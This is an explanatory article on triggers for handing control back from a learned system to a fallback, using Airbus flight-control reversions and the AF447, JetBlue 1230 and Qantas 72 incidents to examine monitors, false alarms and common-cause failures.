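# Detecting when a learned system has left its competence envelope, as a trigger for reverting control

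## What it means to hand back control when competence runs out

A reversion is a switch of control from a capable but suspect system to a fallback: a simpler program, a safe manoeuvre such as stopping at the roadside, or a person. Airliners have had automatic reversions for decades. When an Airbus's flight computers lose too many sensors, they switch from the program that normally controls the aircraft to a simpler one that needs less information. Engineers would like something similar for machine-learning systems, which now read medical scans, drive cars and write software. These systems do well on some inputs and badly on others, but their output often looks the same in both cases, so it is hard to notice the change in time to hand back control.

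In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which work out how far to move each of the surfaces on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. The rule the computers follow is called a control law, and ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, describes three of them in its 2011 report on an Airbus A330. Under normal law, the computers also keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, loads, altitudes and angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) within which it can fly safely. For example, a pilot who pushes the stick fully to one side can bank the aircraft to 67 degrees but no further, according to *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary. Alternate law takes over after certain failures and lacks some of these protections, including the one that keeps the wing from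 stalling, or losing lift at too steep an angle. After further failures, direct law takes over. It moves the surfaces in proportion to the stick, and nothing prevents the pilot from leaving the envelope. Boeing's 777 has a similar sequence of normal, secondary and direct modes.

Each step down depends less on the sensors. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006), written by three of the company's engineers, explains that direct law adjusts its response only to the position of the slats and flaps, the movable panels on the wing's edges. It therefore still works when all three units that measure airspeed and orientation have failed. A fallback, whatever takes control after a reversion, is of little use if it depends on the part that has just failed.

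Traverse and colleagues describe the functional specification that Airbus engineers write before the software. It covers the control laws, the checks on incoming data and the conditions for changing from one law to another, so an engineer can look up what the aircraft should do in a given state. The engineers write it in a graphical language whose symbols all have formal definitions, and a tool turns much of the specification into code.

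A learned system has no such document for the part that matters most. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, outlines the usual procedure, supervised learning. Developers collect examples with the right answers attached. An algorithm runs them through the model, uses a cost function to measure how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its accuracy. A traffic-sign detector can learn to recognise stop signs this way without anybody writing a rule for what one looks like. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes systems that gain their capability "by learning rather than design". In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) adds that nobody can separate such a model's behaviour from the data and learning process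 behind it.

Developers therefore have to test a learned system to find out where it works. Its competence envelope is the set of situations in which it performs acceptably. Unlike the flight envelope, it is not defined by a list of speeds and angles, and nobody specifies its limits in advance.

Aviation's safety standard is also far stricter than ordinary practice in machine learning. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, who chaired a study committee on the subject, says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while designers of safety-critical systems want an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The figures are not quite comparable, because the aviation requirement, as Traverse and colleagues give it, is a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic combination of failures, and most wrong answers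 from an image classifier would not bring down an aircraft. Even so, some other safeguard would have to make up much of the gap of seven orders of magnitude, and reversion is one candidate.

### Three events that can call for a reversion

Airliner control laws deal mainly with component failures, such as a sensor sticking or a computer stopping. Comparison monitoring detects these failures well because the aircraft carries several copies of the important parts and the computers can check one against another.

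A system can meet conditions outside the range it was designed for even when every part is working. The A330 has a special control law for some of these cases. If the aircraft banks beyond 125 degrees, for instance, its computers switch to an "abnormal attitudes" law. BEA, the French accident investigator, mentions this law in its 2012 report on Air France flight 447, an A330 lost over the Atlantic in 2009. For a learned system, the corresponding range is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its designers say it is meant to operate. A car's ODD might exclude snow, or roads outside Europe.

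A system can also meet a case it handles badly while everything works and conditions are as intended. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training images may have included so few examples that the model never learned it. The model may also fail to recognise another European sign because of how the developers set up the training, which is a gap in the model itself. With either European sign, the camera is clean, the computer works and the car is on a road where it belongs. If the detector's stated confidence does not drop either, the result is silent competence loss, a fall in performance that produces no error message, disagreement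 or loss of confidence.

Much research looks for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those unlike the model's training data. That approach suits the Chinese sign and probably the rare one. It suits the gap in the model less well, since the picture itself may look ordinary. Hodge and colleagues also apply the term OOD to such gaps, which is reasonable for their purposes but obscures how different the detection problem is.

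In practice, these events are hard to tell apart. Hodge and colleagues list a blurred camera, a loosened sensor mount and a temperature reading in the wrong units among the causes of unfamiliar data, so a broken part may appear to the learned system only as a strange input. The opposite happened on flight 447. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes from which the aircraft derives its airspeed. The BEA found no malfunction in the computers that control the probes' heating, and explains that too many ice crystals can exceed the conditions for which the probes are qualified. But the flight computers received unreliable airspeed readings and treated them as they would a sensor fault.

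### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is the signal and decision rule that start a reversion. In the A330's airspeed check, whose logic the BEA sets out, the signal is a set of airspeed readings from three separate systems. The computers monitor how far the readings differ and how fast the value they settle on is changing. If that value falls by more than the threshold of 30 knots in one second, the control law changes to a form of alternate law. The test for a sudden fall is useful because three probes that ice up together might still give similar readings.

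A trigger also needs a *persistence time*, which is how long a disagreement must last before the monitor acts on it. Without one, every electrical flicker would start a reversion. The same applies to restoring trust. On the A330, the guidance bars on the pilots' displays vanish when too few data sources are valid, and return only after the sources have been valid again for about one second. A longer persistence time filters out more blips but leaves less time for whoever has to recover the situation.

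Handing back control requires a fallback and enough time for it to work. The time needed depends on the hazard and on who takes over. *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (Airbus, 2023) describes a warning on the H160 helicopter that sounds five to seven seconds before the rotor enters a state in which it loses lift. Airbus says this gives a pilot who is already flying the helicopter enough time to avoid that state.

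On Air France Flight 447, the trigger for handing back control worked, but the pilots were not ready to take over. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight controls reacted as designed when they rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic throttle, and reverted to a control law with fewer protections. The change startled the pilots. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the BEA's conclusion that in the minute after the autopilot disconnected, failed attempts to understand the problem and a breakdown in cooperation made each other worse until the crew no longer understood the situation at all. All 228 people aboard died, although the kind of ice blockage that disrupted the air data generally clears after one or two minutes.

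EASA concludes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", because the person also needs training, alerts, and workable means of override and recovery. Some future aircraft may have no human in the loop, and draft guidance that EASA published in June 2026 extends to operations where the human is remote or absent. Without a human, the fallback would have to be a simpler machine or a safe manoeuvre.

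### Missed detections and false alarms

A monitor can let a failure through, which is a missed detection, or reject a correct output, which is a false alarm. Most monitors compute a score, such as the gap between two airspeeds or a model's uncertainty about its own answer, and sound an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Because some correct outputs score high and some failures score low, lowering the threshold catches more failures but also rejects more correct outputs.

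The A330's stall warning shows designers making this choice. In cruise the aircraft flies at an angle of attack of about 2 to 3 degrees. Under normal law the warning does not sound until 23 degrees, which the ATSB explains prevents unwarranted activations. The high threshold adds little risk because the computers keep the aircraft from stalling. Under alternate law that protection is gone, so the warning has to come much sooner. In fast cruise, the BEA puts the threshold at around 1.5 degrees above the angle at which the aircraft is already flying. To limit false alarms further, the designers made the warning switch off when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, because the angle sensors need a good flow of air to give a valid reading. As a result, an aircraft that has stalled gets no warning if its measured airspeeds are that low.

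### Why most alarms can be false

How much a person should believe an alarm depends on how often the system fails. Suppose a learned system errs once in 1,000 decisions, and a detector flags 95% of its errors but also 5% of its correct outputs. Over 100,000 decisions, the system makes 100 errors, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 correct outputs. Of the 5,090 alarms, 95 are real, or about 2%.

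In general, if *p* is the system's error rate, *d* the share of errors the detector catches and *f* the share of correct outputs it rejects, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Raising *d* to 100% barely changes the answer, which stays at about 2% because it depends almost entirely on *f*. For even half of the alarms to be real, the detector could reject only about one correct output in 1,000, which is roughly the error rate of the system it monitors.

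Moving the threshold can achieve this, but only with a tradeoff. The table assumes that the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for errors, placed so that the first row matches the example. Real scores rarely fit such curves this closely, but the pattern is typical.

| Correct outputs rejected | Errors caught, of 100 | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
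|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 83 | 17 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 42 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 33 | 67 | 10 | 77% |

When the detector is strict enough that most of its alarms are real, it misses two errors in three. A persistence time can help somewhat. Requiring the detector to flag two decisions in a row would cut a false-alarm rate of 5% to 0.25% if successive false alarms were independent. But successive camera frames look nearly alike, so a false alarm on one frame will often repeat on the next, and the real gain is smaller.

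If the system makes one decision a minute, a person monitoring the detector in the first row will hear an alarm about every 20 minutes. A real alarm comes about once every 17 and a half hours, so the person can easily work two shifts without one. Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 98% of the time, but would let through every error the detector had caught. EASA warns that operators may under-trust a system's outputs as well as over-trust them, and at these rates it is reasonable to distrust the alarm. Traverse and colleagues report a milder form of this problem in aviation, where a fault monitor that is too "talkative" becomes a burden to the airline.

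The detector still reduces errors. Among the outputs it lets pass, only about one in 19,000 is wrong, compared with one in 1,000 without it. If the fallback is automatic and has only minor drawbacks, such as a slower but safer program, that improvement may justify a needless reversion on one decision in 20. It is much harder to justify when each reversion interrupts a person.

Suppose that a system has left its competence envelope and now errs once in 10 decisions. With the same detector, 68% of alarms flag actual errors, and alarms sound on 14% of decisions, up from 5%. A rise in the alarm rate may therefore be better evidence of this change than any single alarm. This assumes that the detector still catches 95% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs in the new conditions, but its designers are likely to have the least evidence for either figure when conditions are unfamiliar.

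## How flight computers check one another: the Airbus A330 and A340

The A330 and A340 share a flight control system, in which three primary computers (PRIMs) and two simpler secondary computers (SECs) move the control surfaces. *In-flight upset* (2011), the ATSB's final report on a Qantas A330 that twice pitched down in 2008 without a command from its pilots, explains how these computers check themselves, one another and their sensors for faults.

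One primary, normally PRIM 1, acts as the master. It calculates how far every surface should move under the current control law and sends these orders to the other computers, which drive the hydraulic actuators of particular surfaces. PRIM 1 also drives the elevators, the hinged panels on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. If it can no longer drive them, PRIM 2 takes over, then SEC 1, then SEC 2, but a computer that loses one function can still perform its others.

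### Two channels in every computer

Each computer has a command channel and a monitor channel, which Traverse and colleagues compare to two independent computers placed side by side. The command channel calculates the orders and drives the actuators, while the monitor channel repeats the calculation and compares the results. Each channel has its own processor, memory, power supply and input and output circuits, so a failed chip in one should not affect the other's result. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels from the same specification, so the channels are less likely to share a coding mistake, but a mistake in the specification would affect both.

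The monitor channel makes two comparisons:

1. If the computer is the master, the monitor channel checks its orders. When the two channels' orders differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, the whole computer shuts down, a fault message appears in the cockpit and the next primary becomes master.
2. If the computer is driving a surface, the monitor channel checks where the surface is against where it should be. A lasting disagreement costs the computer only that function. The next computer in line for the surface takes over.

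The second check has a much shorter persistence time, which makes sense because a surface in the wrong place is already disturbing the aircraft.

The two channels' clocks are deliberately unsynchronised, so the channels sample the sensors at slightly different moments. The ATSB says this makes the monitoring more robust, presumably because a momentary glitch may reach one channel and miss the other. But the channels will also differ slightly whenever a reading is changing quickly, so the thresholds in both checks have to allow for this.

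When a flight computer's two channels disagree, it cannot determine which is right, so it stops altogether. Traverse and colleagues describe relays that cut the failed computer's links to the outside, so that it sends no signals instead of wrong ones. The other computers are "hot spares", already powered and running, and one of them can take over almost instantly with little or no jerk on the control surfaces. Keeping the spares powered also reveals hidden faults before the spares are needed.

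A computer can safely shut down at every lasting disagreement only if enough others remain. On the A340-600, a later and longer version of the A340, four computers can control pitch, and any one of them is sufficient. Three would meet the safety objectives, but Airbus added the fourth so that the aircraft could take off with one broken. The spare computers also make false alarms less disruptive. If PRIM 1 shuts down needlessly, PRIM 2 can run the same control law equally well, and the passengers are unlikely to notice.

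### Checking the sensors

Two channels that receive the same wrong airspeed will compute the same wrong order, so the computers need separate checks on incoming data. The data come from three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs), which all send their readings to every primary computer. Each unit has an air-data part, which uses probes on the fuselage to measure quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack, and an inertial part, which uses internal instruments to track the aircraft's position and orientation.

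The first check relies on the unit to detect its own faults. The unit sends each value with a validity flag, and the primary ignores any value flagged as invalid. If the unit doesn't detect a fault, it can send a wrong value flagged as valid.

The second check compares the three units. Suppose their airspeed readings are 270, 271 and 310 knots. The median, or middle value, is 271, and the third reading is 39 knots from it. If a reading differs from the median by more than a threshold for longer than a set period, the primary rejects the relevant part of that unit for the rest of the flight, even if its readings return to normal. For angle of attack, the primaries make this comparison 25 times a second and reject the unit's air data after one second of disagreement.

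For most quantities, the primary also uses the median as its input to the control law, which protects the aircraft during the persistence time. In the example, the control law receives 271 knots from the start, even before the computer decides whether to reject the third unit. Angle of attack followed a different rule because its sensors sit on different sides of the fuselage, and a flaw in that rule led to the Qantas accident.

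The crew gets no warning or caution message when a primary rejects a unit in this way. The pilots do not need to do anything while two good units remain, and a message would distract them. But they may not know how much redundancy they have lost. If the two remaining units then disagree, there is no majority to show which one is wrong.

As units drop out, the computers change the control law. According to Traverse and colleagues, when only one ADIRU remains, the computers can partially check it against independent sources, such as an accelerometer. They also stop enforcing the limits of the flight envelope and warn the pilots instead. These protections can overrule the pilot, and one that acts on a false angle of attack can push the nose down when nothing is wrong, so the system should keep them only while the data are trustworthy.

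### How rare a failure must be

Regulators certified the A330 and A340 under European rules that, like the matching US rules, require failures with worse effects to be rarer. The ATSB sets out the definitions and the corresponding numbers.

| Effect | Definition | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | A large reduction in safety margins, a crew too overloaded or distressed to rely on, or serious injury or death for a relatively small proportion of those aboard | 10⁻⁷ |
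| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, deaths, or both | 10⁻⁹ |

Between 1992 and 2009, A330s and A340s flew about 28 million hours. In that many hours, a failure as frequent as the hazardous limit allows would happen about three times, and one as frequent as the catastrophic limit allows would have roughly a 3% chance of happening at least once.

Flying experience therefore can't confirm that the catastrophic target is met. If a type of failure never occurred in 28 million hours, we could say with 95% confidence only that its rate was below about 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is a hundred times the target. So engineers also have to rely on calculation. They list the ways each component can fail and estimate how often each failure happens, which is called failure mode and effects analysis. They also use a fault tree to work backwards from a bad outcome to the combinations of failures that could cause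 it, and then combine the probabilities.

Airbus analysed how the aircraft might receive a false nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. It classified this outcome as hazardous but, according to the ATSB, set itself a stricter probability target than that classification required, 10⁻⁹. Airbus identified one possible cause, two units supplying wrong angles of attack at the same time, and estimated that its probability was below the target. The Qantas aircraft pitched down from a different cause, which the analysis had missed.

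Traverse and colleagues note that the rules for flight controls also forbid any single failure from having a catastrophic result, however unlikely the failure is. This guards against some errors in the probability estimates, since a designer can't excuse a single weak point by claiming that it is very unlikely to fail.

### What the calculation assumes

Comparison monitoring works because the aircraft has one airspeed and the specification determines one correct order for a given set of inputs. Disagreement beyond small differences in measurement and timing therefore means that something has failed. Image classifiers have no such specification, so two of them can disagree about a blurred sign while both work as their developers built them.

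Even an aircraft's specification may be wrong. The ATSB reports widespread agreement among experts that when software contributes to accidents, the usual problem is a flaw in the requirements. The code does what the designers asked for, but they failed to anticipate some state or interaction. Comparing two channels may not reveal such a flaw, because both can carry out the same bad requirement and agree.

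The calculation also holds only if faults are independent. Suppose each of three sensor units starts giving undetected wrong readings once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that two units fail in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the catastrophic target. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that also affects a second unit, the probability rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is 30 times the target. Almost all of the risk then comes from common causes, so separating the units would reduce it much more than making each one more reliable.

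Complete separation is difficult. The A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors and three pitot probes but only two air temperature probes, one of which feeds two of the three ADIRUs. Traverse and colleagues describe a more serious case on an A320, where the air conditioning failed and the rising temperature knocked out both of the main elevator and aileron computers, which were identical.

Airbus's main defence is to give the secondary computers different hardware and software from the primary ones, and a simpler specification that leaves out functions such as flight envelope protection. The company's engineers cite the overheating incident as evidence that these differences are worthwhile. Different hardware has become harder to maintain because there are fewer suppliers of electronic components, so two teams that choose parts independently may well choose some of the same ones. The teams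 now agree in advance to choose different parts. It is less certain whether separately written software fails independently.

Finally, it must be possible to estimate the failure rates. This is feasible for a sensor or a power supply with a long service record, but much less so for design errors. US guidance from 1988, which the ATSB quotes, says it is "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that remain after testing. Instead of a failure probability for software, regulators require a more rigorous development process for more critical software, so the probability of 10⁻⁹ mostly describes hardware.

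### Air France 447: a reversion that the crew could not use

On Air France flight 447, the same icing affected airspeed probes that were supposed to back one another up, so their failures were not independent as assumed. The disagreeing airspeeds still triggered a reversion, but the startled crew lost control of the aircraft.

In *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, a talk to a working group on dependable computing, Traverse (2026) describes a new cockpit concept meant to give the crew enough time and data in all conditions to assess the situation and make a good decision. This would help with such handovers.

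### JetBlue 1230: five seconds in a well-tested design

On 30 October 2025, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark as JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to text from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). Of the 124 people aboard, 22 had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

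The older A320 also uses command and monitor channels. Its main computers for pitch are two elevator aileron computers (ELACs). BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice based on information from the US authorities, says that the aircraft pitched down for 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that this probably happened during a switch from one ELAC to the other. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identifies ELAC 2 as the cause.

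*The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (Wise, 2026) gives a fuller account, in which one ELAC wrongly calculated that the nose was too high and pushed it down, and the other detected the problem within seconds and took over. If so, the reversion worked but came too late to prevent injuries. The BEA's wording is also compatible with the possibility that the switch between ELACs helped to cause the movement.

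Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. It told airlines in an alert, also quoted by AeroInside, that the vulnerable computer was the ELAC B model running software version L104. European and US regulators issued emergency orders the same day, requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight, because in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength.

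About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. By 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 still needed the modification. ch-aviation, an airline news service, described the software fix as essentially a reversal of a recent update, which took a few hours at most. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. Unnamed sources in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) put their number at about 1,000. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the order covers 2,007 US aircraft, of which only about 550 might need the change, at three hours of labour each.

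Space-weather specialists doubted that the Sun was responsible. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. But *Single Event Upset*, published by SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, reports that no burst of solar protons was in progress on 30 October and that a cosmic ray is more likely. The particle's source affects estimates of how often the fault might recur, since a solar storm can affect many aircraft at once while cosmic rays arrive all the time. The repair depends less on the source, because the software has to cope with a flipped bit whatever caused it.

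The evidence that a bit flipped is indirect. SIDC says that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out every other scenario. According to Wise, engineers who examined the ELACs found no physical damage or design flaw. That is consistent with a flipped bit, which need not leave any damage, but also with a cause that nobody had thought to test.

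Comparison monitoring should also catch a flipped bit in one channel, since the other channel has its own memory. Wise reports that L104 failed to catch the error before it moved the elevators. The NTSB's text on NTSB Reports mentions "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor, based on Airbus's preliminary assessment, but does not explain the flaw. If Airbus is right, a software update weakened the protection against a known type of hardware fault, and testing before release did not reveal the problem.

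The official findings remain tentative. The NTSB released its preliminary report on 29 January 2026 but had not released its final report when Wise's article appeared in August. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft but calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

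## False data accepted as valid: Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) began sending false readings. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down in response to a false angle of attack from that unit. The aircraft was not close to a stall. It carried three units so that the computers would not act on false data from just one, and the other two were working normally.

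The autopilot had disconnected two seconds after the fault began, and the crew had been receiving brief, false warnings of both a stall and excessive speed. When the nose dropped, the captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It pitched to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, threw most of the people not strapped in against the ceiling, and lost 690 feet before the captain recovered the altitude. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down. Of the 315 people aboard, at least 119 were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the ATSB. More than 60 passengers had been seated with their seat belts unfastened.

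### An altitude labelled as an angle

An ADIRU sends each reading as a string of 32 bits. Eight of them form a label that identifies the quantity, such as altitude or angle of attack, and others hold the value and the validity flag. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably been attaching the value of one quantity to the label of another.

The recorded values fit this explanation well. In an altitude reading, the four largest bits in use stand for 32,768, 16,384, 8,192 and 4,096 feet. In an angle-of-attack reading, the same bits stand for 45, 22.5, 11.25 and 5.625 degrees. At 37,000 feet, the bits for 32,768 and 4,096 are on. Read as an angle of attack, those two bits mean 45 + 5.625 = 50.625 degrees, the false value the flight recorder captured just before both pitch-downs. The true angle was about 2 degrees. Later, as the aircraft descended through 12,492 feet, the recorder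 captured a false reading of 16.875 degrees, which matches that altitude in the same way.

Some later false angles did not match the altitude at the time, so the explanation may be incomplete. Investigators never found the exact mechanism. They judged a software bug, a lasting hardware fault and electromagnetic interference unlikely, and had too little evidence to say whether a high-energy particle triggered the fault.

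The unit had built-in tests, which its manufacturer estimated would detect 93.5% of failures. The tests worked as designed on this flight and correctly marked the inertial data as invalid, but they let most of the false air data through as valid:

- The range check accepted any angle of attack from −40 to +90 degrees, so 50.6 degrees would have passed. In any case, the unit ran this check before the step at which labels and values got mixed up.
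- The unit added a parity bit, which lets the receiver detect bits that change in transmission, after the mix-up. The bit was therefore correct for a reading that was already wrong.
- Another test sent a dummy reading and checked that it came back unchanged. This tested the transmitters, but not whether real readings carried the right labels.
- A fourth test compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch in level flight, which might have exposed the error. But it needed the inertial data, which the same fault had corrupted, so it would have been inactive. Even a positive result would only have produced a message for maintenance staff.

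### How a false reading got past the comparison

The computers usually take the median of the three sensor readings, which would have excluded the false one. But the median is less suitable for angle of attack because one sensor is on the left of the fuselage and the other two are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, the two on the right can both be wrong by a similar amount. The median would then be one of their readings, even if the left sensor was the most accurate.

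Airbus instead had the computers average the readings from units 1 and 2, which come from opposite sides. They limited how fast this average could change, and still used the median of all three readings as a check. If unit 1 or unit 2 strayed too far from the median, two things happened at once:

1. The computer stopped using current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. It began timing the disagreement, since more than one continuous second would lead it to reject the unit's air data.

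When the 1.2 seconds were up, the computer took one sample of the current average without comparing it with the median or limiting its rate of change. This seems reasonable for the faults the designers had in mind. The computer would reject a unit with a lasting fault after one second, so by 1.2 seconds it would be averaging units 2 and 3. A brief spike would be over by then. Extra spikes during the hold would have no effect because the computer was ignoring current readings.

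The gap was a spike that ended and was followed by another at just the wrong moment. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation, in which unit 2 read a steady 2.3 degrees:

| Time since first spike | Unit 1 reads | Value the computer uses | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.3° | 2.3° | The computer averages units 1 and 2 |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | The hold and the one-second timer both start |
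| Less than 1 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | The spike ends, so the computer does not reject unit 1 |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 26° | The hold ends while a new spike is present, and the computer accepts the average |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 26° | The computer commands the nose down |
| After 1.6 s | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° | The command continues until the value is low enough |

The value of 26 degrees, roughly the average of 50.6 and 2.3, activated two automatic protections. One, which prevents stalls, moved the elevators by 4 degrees, and the other, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, moved them by a further 6. The total of 10 degrees matches the recorded movement. The limit on the rate of change, which normally keeps false values out, slowed the return to the true value. The protections stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's stick had no effect on pitch.

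The one-second rule never rejected unit 1 because it required a disagreement to last a full second without a break, and each spike was shorter than that. The rule also ignored earlier spikes. The flight recorder captured 42 false angles of attack from unit 1 before landing, although it recorded only one value a second and the unit sent 16. A rule that counted disagreements over several minutes could have rejected the unit long before it sent that many.

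A larger error might have done less harm, because the computers would have reverted to alternate law, without the stall protection, if the value they used had exceeded 30 degrees. That value was the average of the readings from units 1 and 2, so with unit 2 at 2.3 degrees, unit 1 would have had to read above 57.7 degrees. The actual false reading was implausible for an airliner in cruise, but averaging kept the value below the limit.

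### The reversion that removed the wrong parts

The comparison between each computer's command and monitor channels detected a disagreement during the pitch-down. Both channels were running the same flawed algorithm, but their clocks were not synchronised, so they accepted the false value at slightly different moments and briefly calculated different elevator positions. The difference lasted long enough for PRIM 1, the master, to lose control of the elevators. PRIM 3 took over as master and shut down within seconds for a similar reason, leaving PRIM 2 in charge.

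The crew then reset PRIM 3, following the instructions in the fault message. During the second pitch-down, PRIM 2 and PRIM 3 dropped out in the same way. PRIM 1 became master again, but it could no longer run normal law because of its earlier fault, so the aircraft reverted to alternate law.

This reversion was useful because it removed the stall protection, which was part of how the system could have responded to another false angle. But it was largely luck, since the channels disagreed only about timing. The system had dropped functions from three computers that were working as designed, while the unit sending false data stayed in use until landing. Before the pitch-downs, the pilots received no message to switch off that unit's air data. They had a message about its inertial part and a long, constantly changing list of other faults, none of which suggested a danger to the flight controls.

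### How the flaw entered the design

Airbus first gave the A330 and A340 the A320's angle-of-attack algorithm. That algorithm had no 1.2-second hold. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, the two sensors on one side temporarily gave wrong readings, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the other side. Airbus responded by redesigning the algorithm, which introduced the flaw.

The company considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could safely rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so it required the computer to take a fresh reading before starting another hold. The unchecked sample counted as that fresh reading. The designers could not simply have extended the hold until the readings settled, because using old data for too long would also have been dangerous.

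Airbus's safety assessment covered false nose-down commands but missed this cause. The engineers had considered runaway values and spikes from a single unit, and concluded that the algorithm could handle any failure of one unit. They knew spikes occurred, but in their experience a flight had very few, if any. The ADIRU manufacturer's failure analysis did not discuss intermittent faults, although its broad category of "indeterminate output" could be read as including frequent spikes.

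Testing was unlikely to reveal the flaw. Engineers cannot try every sequence of inputs to a flight control system, so they choose tests that check the requirements and the failures they already know about. They would have had little reason to test two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless they already suspected the flaw. Regulators were also unlikely to catch it. EASA told the investigators that a certifying authority would not generally look closely at a change of this type unless it arose from a known or high-profile problem.

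The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically working through every type of input in each of the algorithm's modes, especially at the transitions between modes. That would be a huge task for the whole flight control system but seems feasible for one small algorithm. This approach would have worked only if the engineers had set aside their assumptions about which inputs were realistic. A stricter written requirement might not have helped, because they already believed the algorithm met it.

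Airbus had specified every step of the algorithm, and the computers followed it correctly, yet nobody knew that this pattern of inputs would make it fail. Any monitor can therefore have unknown limits, much as a learned system does, and this is a serious difficulty.

### How rarely it failed

The ATSB knew of only three cases of the unit's fault in over 128 million hours of operation, or about one in 43 million hours. Two of them involved the same unit, which suggests a weakness in its hardware. In the first, in September 2006, that unit produced false stall warnings over 30 minutes, so it must have been sending false angles of attack, but the crew reported no effect on the flight path. Maintenance staff tested the unit afterwards and found no problem, and it stayed in service until the accident two years later.

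The algorithm also filtered out almost all of the spikes on the accident flight. An upset required both a very rare fault and unlucky timing, and only one occurred in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. The ATSB puts the rate at less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure.

A single event is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, a range that extends above the limit. The average also includes aircraft with another manufacturer's ADIRU, which had no known cases of this fault. At the end of 2008, about 44% of the fleet had the affected model. If those aircraft had flown 44% of the hours, their rate would be about 8 × 10⁻⁸, just within the limit and far above Airbus's own target.

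Other conditions in the design limited the consequences. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acts only after the angle has been too high for two seconds, and the computers would reject a unit that gave a false reading for that long. The other protection works only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet after a false command, even if the pilots did nothing. The ATSB therefore considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft.

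On this record, the algorithm was a good monitor but had a serious gap. It may even have prevented more upsets than it caused, since it fixed a problem that had already appeared in flight, but nobody can count any upsets it prevented.

### The redesign

Airbus's first remedy, issued eight days after the accident, was a new procedure for pilots. They were to treat a fault message for the inertial part of one of these units as a trigger to switch off its air data as well, because the unit could be sending false air data without detecting the fault.

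The procedure would sometimes discard good data. Between 2003 and 2008, in about 313,000 flight hours, the Qantas and Jetstar A330 fleet had 21 other events with a fault message for the inertial part alone. Switching off the air data on those flights might have been unnecessary, but two other units would normally have remained available. On 27 December 2008, the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330. The crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and there was no upset.

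Airbus then changed the algorithm. The new version still averages the readings from units 1 and 2, but it has no 1.2-second hold and makes further comparisons among the three readings. It also checks each unit's angle of attack for oscillation, and rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight if it finds a problem. This addresses the main weakness of the one-second rule, which could not detect a series of short faults. Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009, and regulators had certified the permanent software for all but one A330 and A340 model by the end of 2011.

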